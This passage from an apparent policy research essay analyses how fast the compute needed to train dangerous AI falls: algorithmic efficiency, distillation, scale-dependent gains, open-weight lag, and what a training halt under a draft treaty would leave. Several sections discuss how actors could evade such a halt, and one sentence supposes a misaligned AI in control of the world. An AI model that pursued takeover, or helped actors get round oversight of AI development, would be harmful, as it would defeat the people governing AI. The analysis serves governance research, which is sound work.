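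The same reader proposed two separate rates, one for catching up with wasteful developers and one for catching up with efficient ones. The distinction makes a large difference in figures that Epoch AI published in May 2026. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scores 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot matched it with Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 and took 86 times less compute. But Alibaba had released a model in the same month as Grok 4 that scores 145.8 and took only 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scores 146.5 and took nearly as much compute, 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute requirement therefore fell 86-fold in under seven months if one starts from Grok 4, but barely changed in four months if one starts from Alibaba's model. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and the scores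 are uncertain by several points, but errors of that size would not explain the difference between the two rates.

A suppressor could face this effect directly. If a company builds the first dangerous AI by using a very large amount of compute, other developers might match it within months using a small fraction of that compute, without having to discover anything new.

Scher ran the analysis again without Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which the reader considered similarly wasteful. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. With only the most reliable compute figures, the median was 13-fold. He agreed that the method can't establish any particular number, but eleven of the twelve slopes are steeper than threefold a year. The reader accepted that threefold was too low an estimate of catch-up.

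They also agreed that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at well-known tests, or to have seen the questions. *How far behind are open models?* gives a rough idea of the size of this effect for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Using 17 tests, it found these models four to six months behind the best closed models on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Open-weight models therefore look about four months closer on tests whose questions they could have seen, though the private tests may also be harder or cover other skills. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its index "to prevent gaming".

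Another objection is that some of the apparent saving in training compute may come from using more inference compute, the compute that a model uses when it runs. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which raises their scores without any more pre-training. To complete the index, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million tokens, while the older Qwen2.5-72B wrote 8.5 million. Scher estimates that the runs cost $38 and $3.40, so the newer model cost about eleven times as much to test, although Alibaba had trained it with one-eleventh of the compute. Some of the saving in training was still real, because the two models had also scored about equally on a different set of tests before post-training.

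Scher doesn't think the cost of running a model matters much for catastrophic risk, because it is usually small compared with the budgets of people who might do harm. He cites a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The reader replied that today's models can't yet do anything catastrophic, and that the cost of longer and harder work may well matter. A newer example supports Scher so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, turned unreleased security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. That is about forty times the cost in the earlier study, but many criminals could afford it.

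Prices provide a partial check on Scher's estimate, because they include the cost of longer answers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of test performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Training and running a model are separate costs, so this rate need not match the rate for training compute. But the price would probably have fallen more slowly if developers had partly replaced training compute with inference compute, and Scher counts the result as weak evidence for a lower rate than his.

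### The prediction for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year after that release, the least compute used to train a model that scored 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, one twentieth as much, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. His critic disagreed with his method but made a similar forecast of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

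Nobody can check either forecast just by looking up the scores, because the index has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the version Scher used ended in December 2025, and that the company replaced or reweighted tests several times before his deadline. The first change alone lowered the top score from 73 to about 50, VentureBeat reported. Alibaba's small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 43 on version 4.0 but 18.2 on version 4.3, according to two editions of Doubleword's product page, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*. In late October 2026, the best score that Willison (2026) reported for any model in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* was 58. Read literally, the prediction failed because no model at all reached 65, but Scher plainly didn't mean it to be read that way.

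A fairer test is whether a much cheaper model had matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by the deadline. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released on 16 April 2026, probably had. It scored 43 on version 4.0, one point above the best open-weight model of January 2026, when DeepSeek's model had already been out for three months. Epoch AI's index also suggests this. Alibaba's previous model of the same size scores 144.9 on it, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the successor to the model in Scher's prediction, scores 146.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

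The training compute is harder to establish because Epoch AI gives no estimate for these small Qwen models. Like the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, they use about 3 billion weights per token. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on as much text as that older model, training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what DeepSeek used. That reduction is within both forecasters' intervals but smaller than either thought most likely.

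Alibaba may well have used more text. Epoch AI found that developers of open-weight models had raised the ratio of training text to active weights about threefold a year. If Alibaba did the same between the two models, the newer one took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside both intervals. The compute needed could also be lower, because a model trained with less may have reached the level between April and September. Alibaba's small models improved a great deal over that time. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that a model with 27 billion weights had come within a point of one with 1.7 trillion. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 32 on nearly the same version of the index.

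The best available guess is therefore a fall of about fivefold over the year, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way. It is compatible with Scher's 20-fold estimate only because his interval is so wide.

### Learning from a stronger model

Part of the catch-up comes from distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next, but a teacher's output can include its probabilities for every possible next word. The student then learns more from each example, because it also sees which other words were nearly right. Developers who can use the teacher only through a paid service often get just its text, but they can still use that text as synthetic data (training material written by a model), such as worked solutions to thousands of mathematical problems.

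An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer weights, and that training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. On a graph of compute against date, this would look like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, ignoring the lost 3 percent of capability. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so a developer without BERT would have had to train it first, and would have used 103 percent of BERT's training compute in total.

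This matters for using Scher's rate in a forecast. He deliberately includes distilled models because followers will normally use whatever models exist. That is reasonable for measuring how fast capabilities have spread. But if nobody has yet built dangerous AI, followers have no dangerous model to distill, and the coalition needs to know how fast the compute requirement would fall without one.

Researchers can't easily separate the two, because developers seldom disclose whose outputs they trained on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models from its main estimate and found similar rates when it included them. This is weak evidence that distillation is not the main cause of the fast rates, because the study could exclude only the models it could identify as distilled. Its main estimate also depended on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Using the line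 method, as Scher did, the paper found falls of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but it describes the method as unreliable.

In 2026 American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and for about two months afterwards Chinese developers released no flagship models. Some observers concluded that the Chinese companies had depended on distilling American models. In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best American models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, regards the release as a direct counterexample to that conclusion, and argues that distillation can help a follower catch up but can't put it in the lead. Moonshot had earlier denied that its previous model, Kimi K3, was a product of distillation, and credited improvements such as a new optimizer and new attention designs.

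The case is not clear-cut, because Moonshot has an obvious interest in denying distillation, and any developer could have collected outputs before the defences were in place or found ways around them afterwards. But the case does count against the strongest form of the accusation, that Chinese progress would stop as soon as the models being distilled became harder to access.

### Teachers that nobody can withdraw

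A government can order a company to shut down its AI service, but it can't recall weights that people worldwide have already downloaded. Open-weight models also have an advantage over closed ones for distillation, because anyone with the weights can see all the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. How useful these models are to someone evading a halt depends on how far they are behind the best closed models.

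In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on a scale that stays constant from year to year. For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days since its release. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

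| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These lags show no clear trend since 2024. Epoch AI's averages, on its own index, are similar, at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. All these figures compare public releases, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind the most capable systems in existence is therefore probably longer.

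The lag is also longer in cybersecurity, which is more relevant to danger than what most tests measure. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026, scored where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short tasks as a closed model from four months earlier, and matched one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap in cybersecurity may be narrowing. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

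The lag measures time and gives little information about compute. Moonshot and Amazon are large companies with large clusters, so a lag of three months doesn't mean that a small laboratory could train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after Claude Fable 5.1. The lag does determine how good the teacher models still available after a halt would be.

If a coalition had stopped all large training runs on 3 December 2026, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched the public frontier of early September. The compute needed to train another system of that ability would therefore hardly matter, although distillation could produce a smaller version that runs on cheaper hardware. Compute would matter more for training a more capable system, because there would be no stronger downloadable model to distill from.

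A teacher model is still somewhat useful when it is no more capable than the model being trained. Kimi K3.1 Pro could attempt thousands of mathematical or programming problems many times each, a checking program could discard the wrong answers, and a new model could train on the rest. The new model would learn from better work than its teacher usually produces. This is easiest where a program can check answers with little compute, and it is unclear how far it could go in other subjects. People evading the halt could also have released models do AI research.

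For a capability above that of every downloadable model, the pre-training estimates of about threefold a year are a better starting point than Scher's 20-fold, because most of the models they are based on date from before training on other models' outputs became common. They probably understate the rate somewhat, since they leave out post-training, which would keep improving even without a stronger teacher model. But if someone stole the weights of a more capable closed model and posted them online, anyone could download that model and use its outputs to train a better one.

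## Whether the gains reach small projects

A threefold yearly fall in required compute would make it possible to train dangerous AI on home computers in about ten years, but only if better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute, usually growing as compute increases. If most past progress came from such methods, companies with large clusters have gained far more from it than anyone with a single chip.

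### A gain that grows with compute

A model's reducible loss is whatever exceeds E, the constant floor in the earlier scaling law. Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−α) under an old method and b × C^(−β) under a new one, with β greater than α, so that extra compute lowers the loss faster under the new method. An old model trained with C FLOP and a new model trained with C′ FLOP are equally good when

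b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α).

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β),

and the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

Because α/β is less than 1, the last exponent is positive and the gain grows with C. If α and β were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale, as the earlier formula C(t) = C₀ / g(t) assumes.

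The best-studied example is the move from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the Transformer in 2017 and 2018. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models of both kinds and fitted a curve to the reducible loss of each (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). The curves were 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer. Putting these values into the formula gives the following gains.

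| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute a Transformer needs for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 340 |

The gain is much larger when measured from the Transformer's compute. On the same curves, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10^22, a gain of roughly 3,200 rather than 340. Both numbers are correct, but 340 is the saving on the best LSTM that could be trained with 10^22 FLOP, while 3,200 is the saving on a much better model that nobody would have tried to build as an LSTM. Published gains are often of the second kind, and those of Gundlach and colleagues appear to be.

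### Where the gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

In 2024, Ho and colleagues found a rate of improvement that implies pre-training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues began their study to find out which inventions produced that gain.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) by 1.17, and moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, by 1.87. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate made less than 5 percent difference.

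These gains also don't multiply. Four changes separate a modern Transformer from one resembling the 2017 original, and ablating each separately implied a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. The team suggests that parts designed to work together do worse when one is swapped for an older part, so removing them one at a time exaggerates what each contributes. Moving from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a total gain of 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, which small Transformers reach with about 10^15 FLOP. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

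The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and found the difference in exponents used in the table above. The modern Transformer's exponent was hardly better than the older Transformer's, 0.093 against 0.089. So the benefit of switching to Transformers depended strongly on scale, while later refinements helped nearly equally at every scale.

Another change whose benefit depends on scale is how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan's team recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. For ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and the training text 1.9 times as long. Hoffmann's team corrected the rule in 2022. Their version, usually called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained, makes the model 2.8 times as large and the text 3.5 times as long. The formula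 that Gundlach and colleagues derive for this change gives a gain of only about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, rising to 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 times at 10^23. A developer working at the scale of a home computer would therefore have gained little from the correction.

The team extrapolates all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it takes as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and gets a total gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7 and everything else 2.6. Because gains multiply, the team divides the credit by logarithm, so a tenfold gain followed by a thousandfold gain would get a quarter and three quarters of it. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two scale-dependent changes, together get 88 percent. The total corresponds to a 2.1-fold gain per year, compared with 2.8-fold in the earlier study, and leaves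 a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the team thinks the gain over the whole period could be as low as 20-fold. Chips improved by more than that over a similar time.

Later writers often quote a much higher total, 21,400, from the first version of the paper. That figure is an extrapolation to the compute frontier of 2025, which MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, puts at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 gives 6,930 for 2012 to 2023, and the latest text gives 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for about nine tenths of the gain in every version, but the large changes in the total between revisions show that it is still uncertain.

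### Progress relative to what

Scale dependence also makes the measured pace of progress depend on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a case in which developers invent no new algorithms and train mixture-of-experts Transformers with about four times as much compute each year, which matches historical growth. Compared with LSTMs, efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Efficiency doesn't rise at all compared with ordinary Transformers, which use all their weights on every token, because the advantage over them stays at twofold.

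This could have inflated the estimates from scaling laws that include time. These laws attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to the passage of time. If a law uses the same exponent for LSTMs and Transformers, some of the Transformer's growing advantage will look like steady progress from new methods. The size of this effect is uncertain. A reader of an essay discussed below objected that the data contain many models trained after 2018 at different scales, and that if later ones were no better at equal compute, the fit should not find progress. The same reader conceded that the result is very noisy because date and compute rise together so closely in these data. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, largely accepts the criticism of these estimates. In his essay for Epoch AI, he calls almost all existing estimates misleading because they count gains from better data, or from scaling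 up a few old inventions, as gains from new algorithms.

The line method avoids this particular error because it doesn't involve estimating how well an LSTM would have performed with 2023 levels of compute. If people stopped inventing new algorithms, its line would go flat.

### Extrapolating far beyond the experiments

The longest training runs in the study used about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. An H100 at full speed does 10^18 FLOP in under 17 minutes. The curves have to hold over four or five more orders of magnitude to reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the study's first version extended them one order of magnitude beyond that.

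The total therefore depends heavily on the measured exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes kept a share above half throughout.

The LSTM results are less reliable than the Transformer results because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gap. The team did tune the learning rate for each design and try two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse at every size. It also cites a similar case, in which researchers believed for years that an older optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, was far worse for Transformers than the newer Adam, until others found settings that made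 it perform nearly as well.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides one rough outside check on the extrapolation, using translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. The best earlier system for English to German took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a basic Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold gain. A comparison of larger systems for English to French gave a gain of about 50-fold. At the compute of that basic Transformer, the curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 90-fold. The extrapolation may therefore already be too high by a factor of two to four after one or two orders of magnitude. The mismatch may also reflect the different task and the Transformer's 2017 rivals being more refined than a plain LSTM.

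Finally, the team ran no experiments on data or post-training. Ho thinks this matters because AI models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. His own guess of tenfold progress a year includes post-training and is well above any estimate in the study.

### What small models have gained

Some improvements help small projects. Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, whose main benefit appears only with large amounts of compute. They tested several methods on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and measured how many training steps the model needed with each method to match the unmodified version.

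| Method | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The team classifies the methods in the first two rows, and the combination in the third, as compute-independent. FlashAttention, which rearranges a calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data, saves no FLOP but cut training time by about a fifth for the small model and a third for the larger one. The last two methods, which simplify how a Transformer uses earlier tokens, made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about the same, as the team had expected of compute-dependent methods.

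The table fits the theory less neatly than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank considerably when the model roughly doubled in size, so a small project may get more out of them than a large company does. The larger model's figures are also inconsistent. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.42 against 3.54), which should give a gain above 1 by the team's own definition. The experiment tested only two sizes and stopped its runs after a twelfth of the usual training, so it illustrates the distinction better than it measures it.

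In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, a member of the team, guesses that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain. He does not explain how he counts, but his figure is closer to the 88 percent of Gundlach and colleagues than it looks. Removing the two scale-dependent changes shrinks their gain from 3,360-fold to 2.6-fold, a drop of more than 99 percent.

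In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, reaches a similar view from the published record. He argues that apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, better learning algorithms have contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He treats other improvements separately. Methods for handling long texts are important but hard to quantify. Engineering that keeps chips busy has a ceiling, because no chip can be more than fully used, and much of it only offsets the difficulty of coordinating ever larger clusters. That part doesn't help a person with one computer, who has no cluster to coordinate. Better data has helped a lot. Reinforcement learning and similar techniques have added abilities that he thinks an efficiency figure doesn't capture well.

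Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open-source model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this drop combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account is possible, so they don't confirm it. If they are about right, algorithms and data together reduced the required compute 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

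Training a model at the level of GPT-2 with nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s. In 2019, training GPT-2 took OpenAI a week on 32 specialised Google chips. A home computer with a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity would need three to ten days for the nanochat run, if its memory were large enough. Better methods have therefore brought this level of capability to households.

Critics said Byrnes's essay relied too heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who had tested only a handful of methods. One critic listed more than a dozen others used in recent Chinese models, including the Muon optimizer, which the critic considered worth a twofold gain by itself. One of the study's authors answered that it covers progress only up to the first half of 2023 and was never meant to include those methods. In response to such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate of the later gains to tenfold, from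 between threefold and fivefold.

Two more direct measurements also give slow rates at small scale. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train NanoGPT, a small open-source model, as fast as possible. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that algorithms in this contest improved about 1.6-fold a year at fixed data and model size. Patel and Han found almost the same rate when they compared the 2019 recipe and text directly with those of 2025. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains for data and recipes gives a much higher figure, 44-fold, so 1.6 is a better annual factor for their experiment than 1.9.

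The three figures nearly agree partly by coincidence. Patel and Han's figure includes gains from better data, which the NanoGPT figure leaves out, and in their analysis better recipes alone gave only a 1.24-fold gain a year. The NanoGPT contest also drew many people trying to make one small model train quickly, and commercial developers seldom put that much effort into a model of that size.

Careful data selection may even help small projects more than large ones. A small model has little capacity, and poor text wastes it, while a large model can absorb poor text along with the good. Patel and Han therefore suspect that the gains from careful selection shrink at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study that found this pattern for filtering, with a developer who has enough compute doing best not to filter at all. Anyone can download well-filtered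 public text, so a home user gets the full benefit of this improvement. Other useful data may not be available to home users. Google's 2021 model Gopher used about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 used to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning. Byrnes suggests this may be because Gopher trained on about twenty times as much text from books, presumably from Google's own scans, but he also considers better tuning or unpublished methods plausible explanations.

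### Newer methods that seem to favour scale

Gundlach and colleagues treat some inventions as equally useful at every scale. The largest of these is the mixture of experts, which they credit with at most a twofold gain. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this is probably too low and that the gain changes with scale. It cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates conflict on the size of the gain, but in both studies it keeps growing with compute.

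A reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the paper, argued that many comparisons understate the gain from using a mixture of experts instead of an ordinary Transformer. With the same compute budget, the two designs do best with very different numbers of active weights and training tokens, so a study that doesn't tune these separately for each design will miss part of the gain.

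Mixtures of experts have a further disadvantage for small projects that FLOP counts don't measure. The model uses few of its weights on any one token, but the computer must store all of them. Sanderson and colleagues therefore count large memory and fast connections between chips among the method's requirements. A home computer might be fast enough for such a training run but lack the memory to hold the model.

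There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. This training strengthens successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds at a task has little to learn from. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving far sooner than large ones, and thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with scale. But it says nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training. Such a measurement would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training and may be mainly useful for tasks unlike those the model practised on.

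If this is right, the most important advance of the past few years has helped people with little computing power the least. They can partly get around this by distilling a large model already trained with reinforcement learning, if they can obtain one.

### A fall that slows as it approaches the household

A suppressor cares about the compute needed to train AI to a fixed, dangerous level of capability, and that amount presumably starts high. Algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scales therefore have almost their full effect at first. But each one reduces the compute needed, and at that smaller scale the next such improvement helps less.

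A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter if new methods save less at smaller scales. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP today, about what 10,000 H100s do in four months at full speed. Each year, a new method divides the compute previously needed, C, by (C / 10^20)^(1/6), which is a tenfold reduction at 10^26 FLOP and no reduction at 10^20. The requirement falls tenfold in the first year, 6.8-fold in the second and 4.9-fold in the third, but only 1.6-fold in the tenth. After ten years it is about 10^21 FLOP, whereas a tenfold fall every year would have brought it to 10^16.

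If the compute requirement fell tenfold every year, the 30,000- to 100,000-fold gap between 10,000 H100s and one home computer would close in about five years. In the example, it takes seven and a half to ten years. Suppression would have to extend quickly from the largest companies to smaller ones, then more slowly to university groups and individuals. If new methods stopped helping at a higher level, such as 10^22 FLOP, the requirement would never fall to what a home computer can do in four months, and premise 3 would fail.

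At 1.6-fold a year, a rate measured at small scale, the gap would take even longer to close, at 22 to 25 years. This probably overestimates how long small projects would need, because the small-scale measurements leave out post-training and distillation, and the first part of the fall in required compute would happen at scales where gains are larger.

Forethought concludes that the threefold rate in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is too high for a world that limits training runs, and that a fixed limit would remain effective for longer than they expect. The direction of this correction is well supported, at least for pre-training, but its size is not, because the small training runs in these experiments used far less compute than a home computer can supply. At full speed, a home computer does 3 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^20 FLOP in a month, tens of thousands of times more than the 10^16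 FLOP at which algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient. On the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, a Transformer trained at home for that month already has about a thousandfold advantage over the LSTM.

The treaty's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, so the scales that matter most to its inspectors run from about 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP. Nearly all the controlled experiments fall below that range. The leading companies are better placed to know what happens at these scales. Josephson notes that they routinely run experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, and a hundred H100s can do 6 × 10^22 FLOP in a week.

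## Whether algorithms keep improving after frontier projects are stopped

Premise 2 is that the compute needed to train dangerous AI keeps falling after frontier projects are stopped. A suppressor would first stop the companies that run experiments on hundreds of H100s. If better algorithms came only from those companies, the compute needed would stop falling when they closed, and nobody would have to widen the suppression. Whether it keeps falling depends on what researchers need to improve algorithms and how much of that exists outside the large companies.

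### What a halt takes away

To improve algorithms, researchers need ideas and the compute to test them. They occasionally need a very large training run, because some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one. They also increasingly use AI systems to write the code and choose some of the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an economic model of AI research, treats human labour, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one can hold back progress.

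A halt would affect these inputs unequally. It would end the large training runs and remove most of the compute for experiments. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The researchers would lose their jobs, but they would still know how to do the work, and some might continue it at a university, in a country outside the treaty or at home. Published methods and already downloaded model weights would remain available.

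A misaligned AI in control of the world could damage research far more than a coalition of governments would. It could keep the large clusters for itself, close the universities and cut the survivors off from one another. All the evidence below comes from research in a functioning economy, so it applies mainly to suppression by governments.

### Experiments that fit on a few chips

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) calculated how much compute was used to develop 36 improvements in pre-training. He took the improvements from the published descriptions of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of the earlier models that led to them. For each improvement, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. Some of the improvements took only modest amounts of compute.

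| Improvement | Total compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of cutting text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation step (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips (2020) | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

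At full speed, one H100 could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about eleven hours, and a home computer could do it in one and a half to five days. Yet the Transformer accounts for most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 improvements researchers could still have made under a limit on compute. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, which one H100 can supply in a few weeks, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, and this result helps explain why it restricts research as well as chips.

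If all the improvements were equally valuable, losing half of them would mean that required compute fell 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. The gap between 10,000 H100s and a home computer would then take about twenty years to close instead of ten. That is a real delay, but too short for a coalition hoping for several decades.

Barnett's count could be too low or too high as an estimate of the compute this research needs. It includes only published experiments, and researchers may have used much more compute on failed ones. It also leaves out later work that tested whether a method holds up at larger scale. But people with little compute would use it more carefully or run their chips for longer. Barnett's figures are therefore a lower limit on the compute the teams used, though the teams could have needed less.

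A limit on compute tends to block the methods that small projects need least. The Transformer took little compute to discover, but Chinchilla scaling, the other large gain in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, took a lot. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests two reasons why nobody corrected the earlier scaling rule until 2022: the mistake made little difference before training runs became huge, and finding it took a series of massive runs. After a halt, people without large clusters would struggle to make a discovery like that, but it would also be of little use to them. Similarly, ZeRO took about 50 H100-equivalents to test and is of no use to someone with a single chip. Barnett thinks it plausible that strict limits would push researchers towards methods suited to small systems.

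The experiments used to develop algorithmic improvements have become more expensive over time. Excluding improvements that took negligible compute, the FLOP used rose 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold a year. Chips became only about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, so falling prices can't explain the whole rise. If these trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s to develop. Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress.

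This trend may mean that researchers have used up the ideas that need little compute, in which case a halt would hurt research more every year. Or they may just have used whatever compute their employers gave them. Barnett found that teams with faster hardware also used more FLOP, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

The volunteers who compete to train NanoGPT provide partial evidence that algorithms could keep improving after frontier projects are stopped. They use a single machine with eight H100s, and Gundlach found that their algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year. The Muon optimizer came out of this contest, and Moonshot later used it in its far larger Kimi models. But the volunteers could also read everything the large companies published, so their record doesn't show how much progress they would make without that research.

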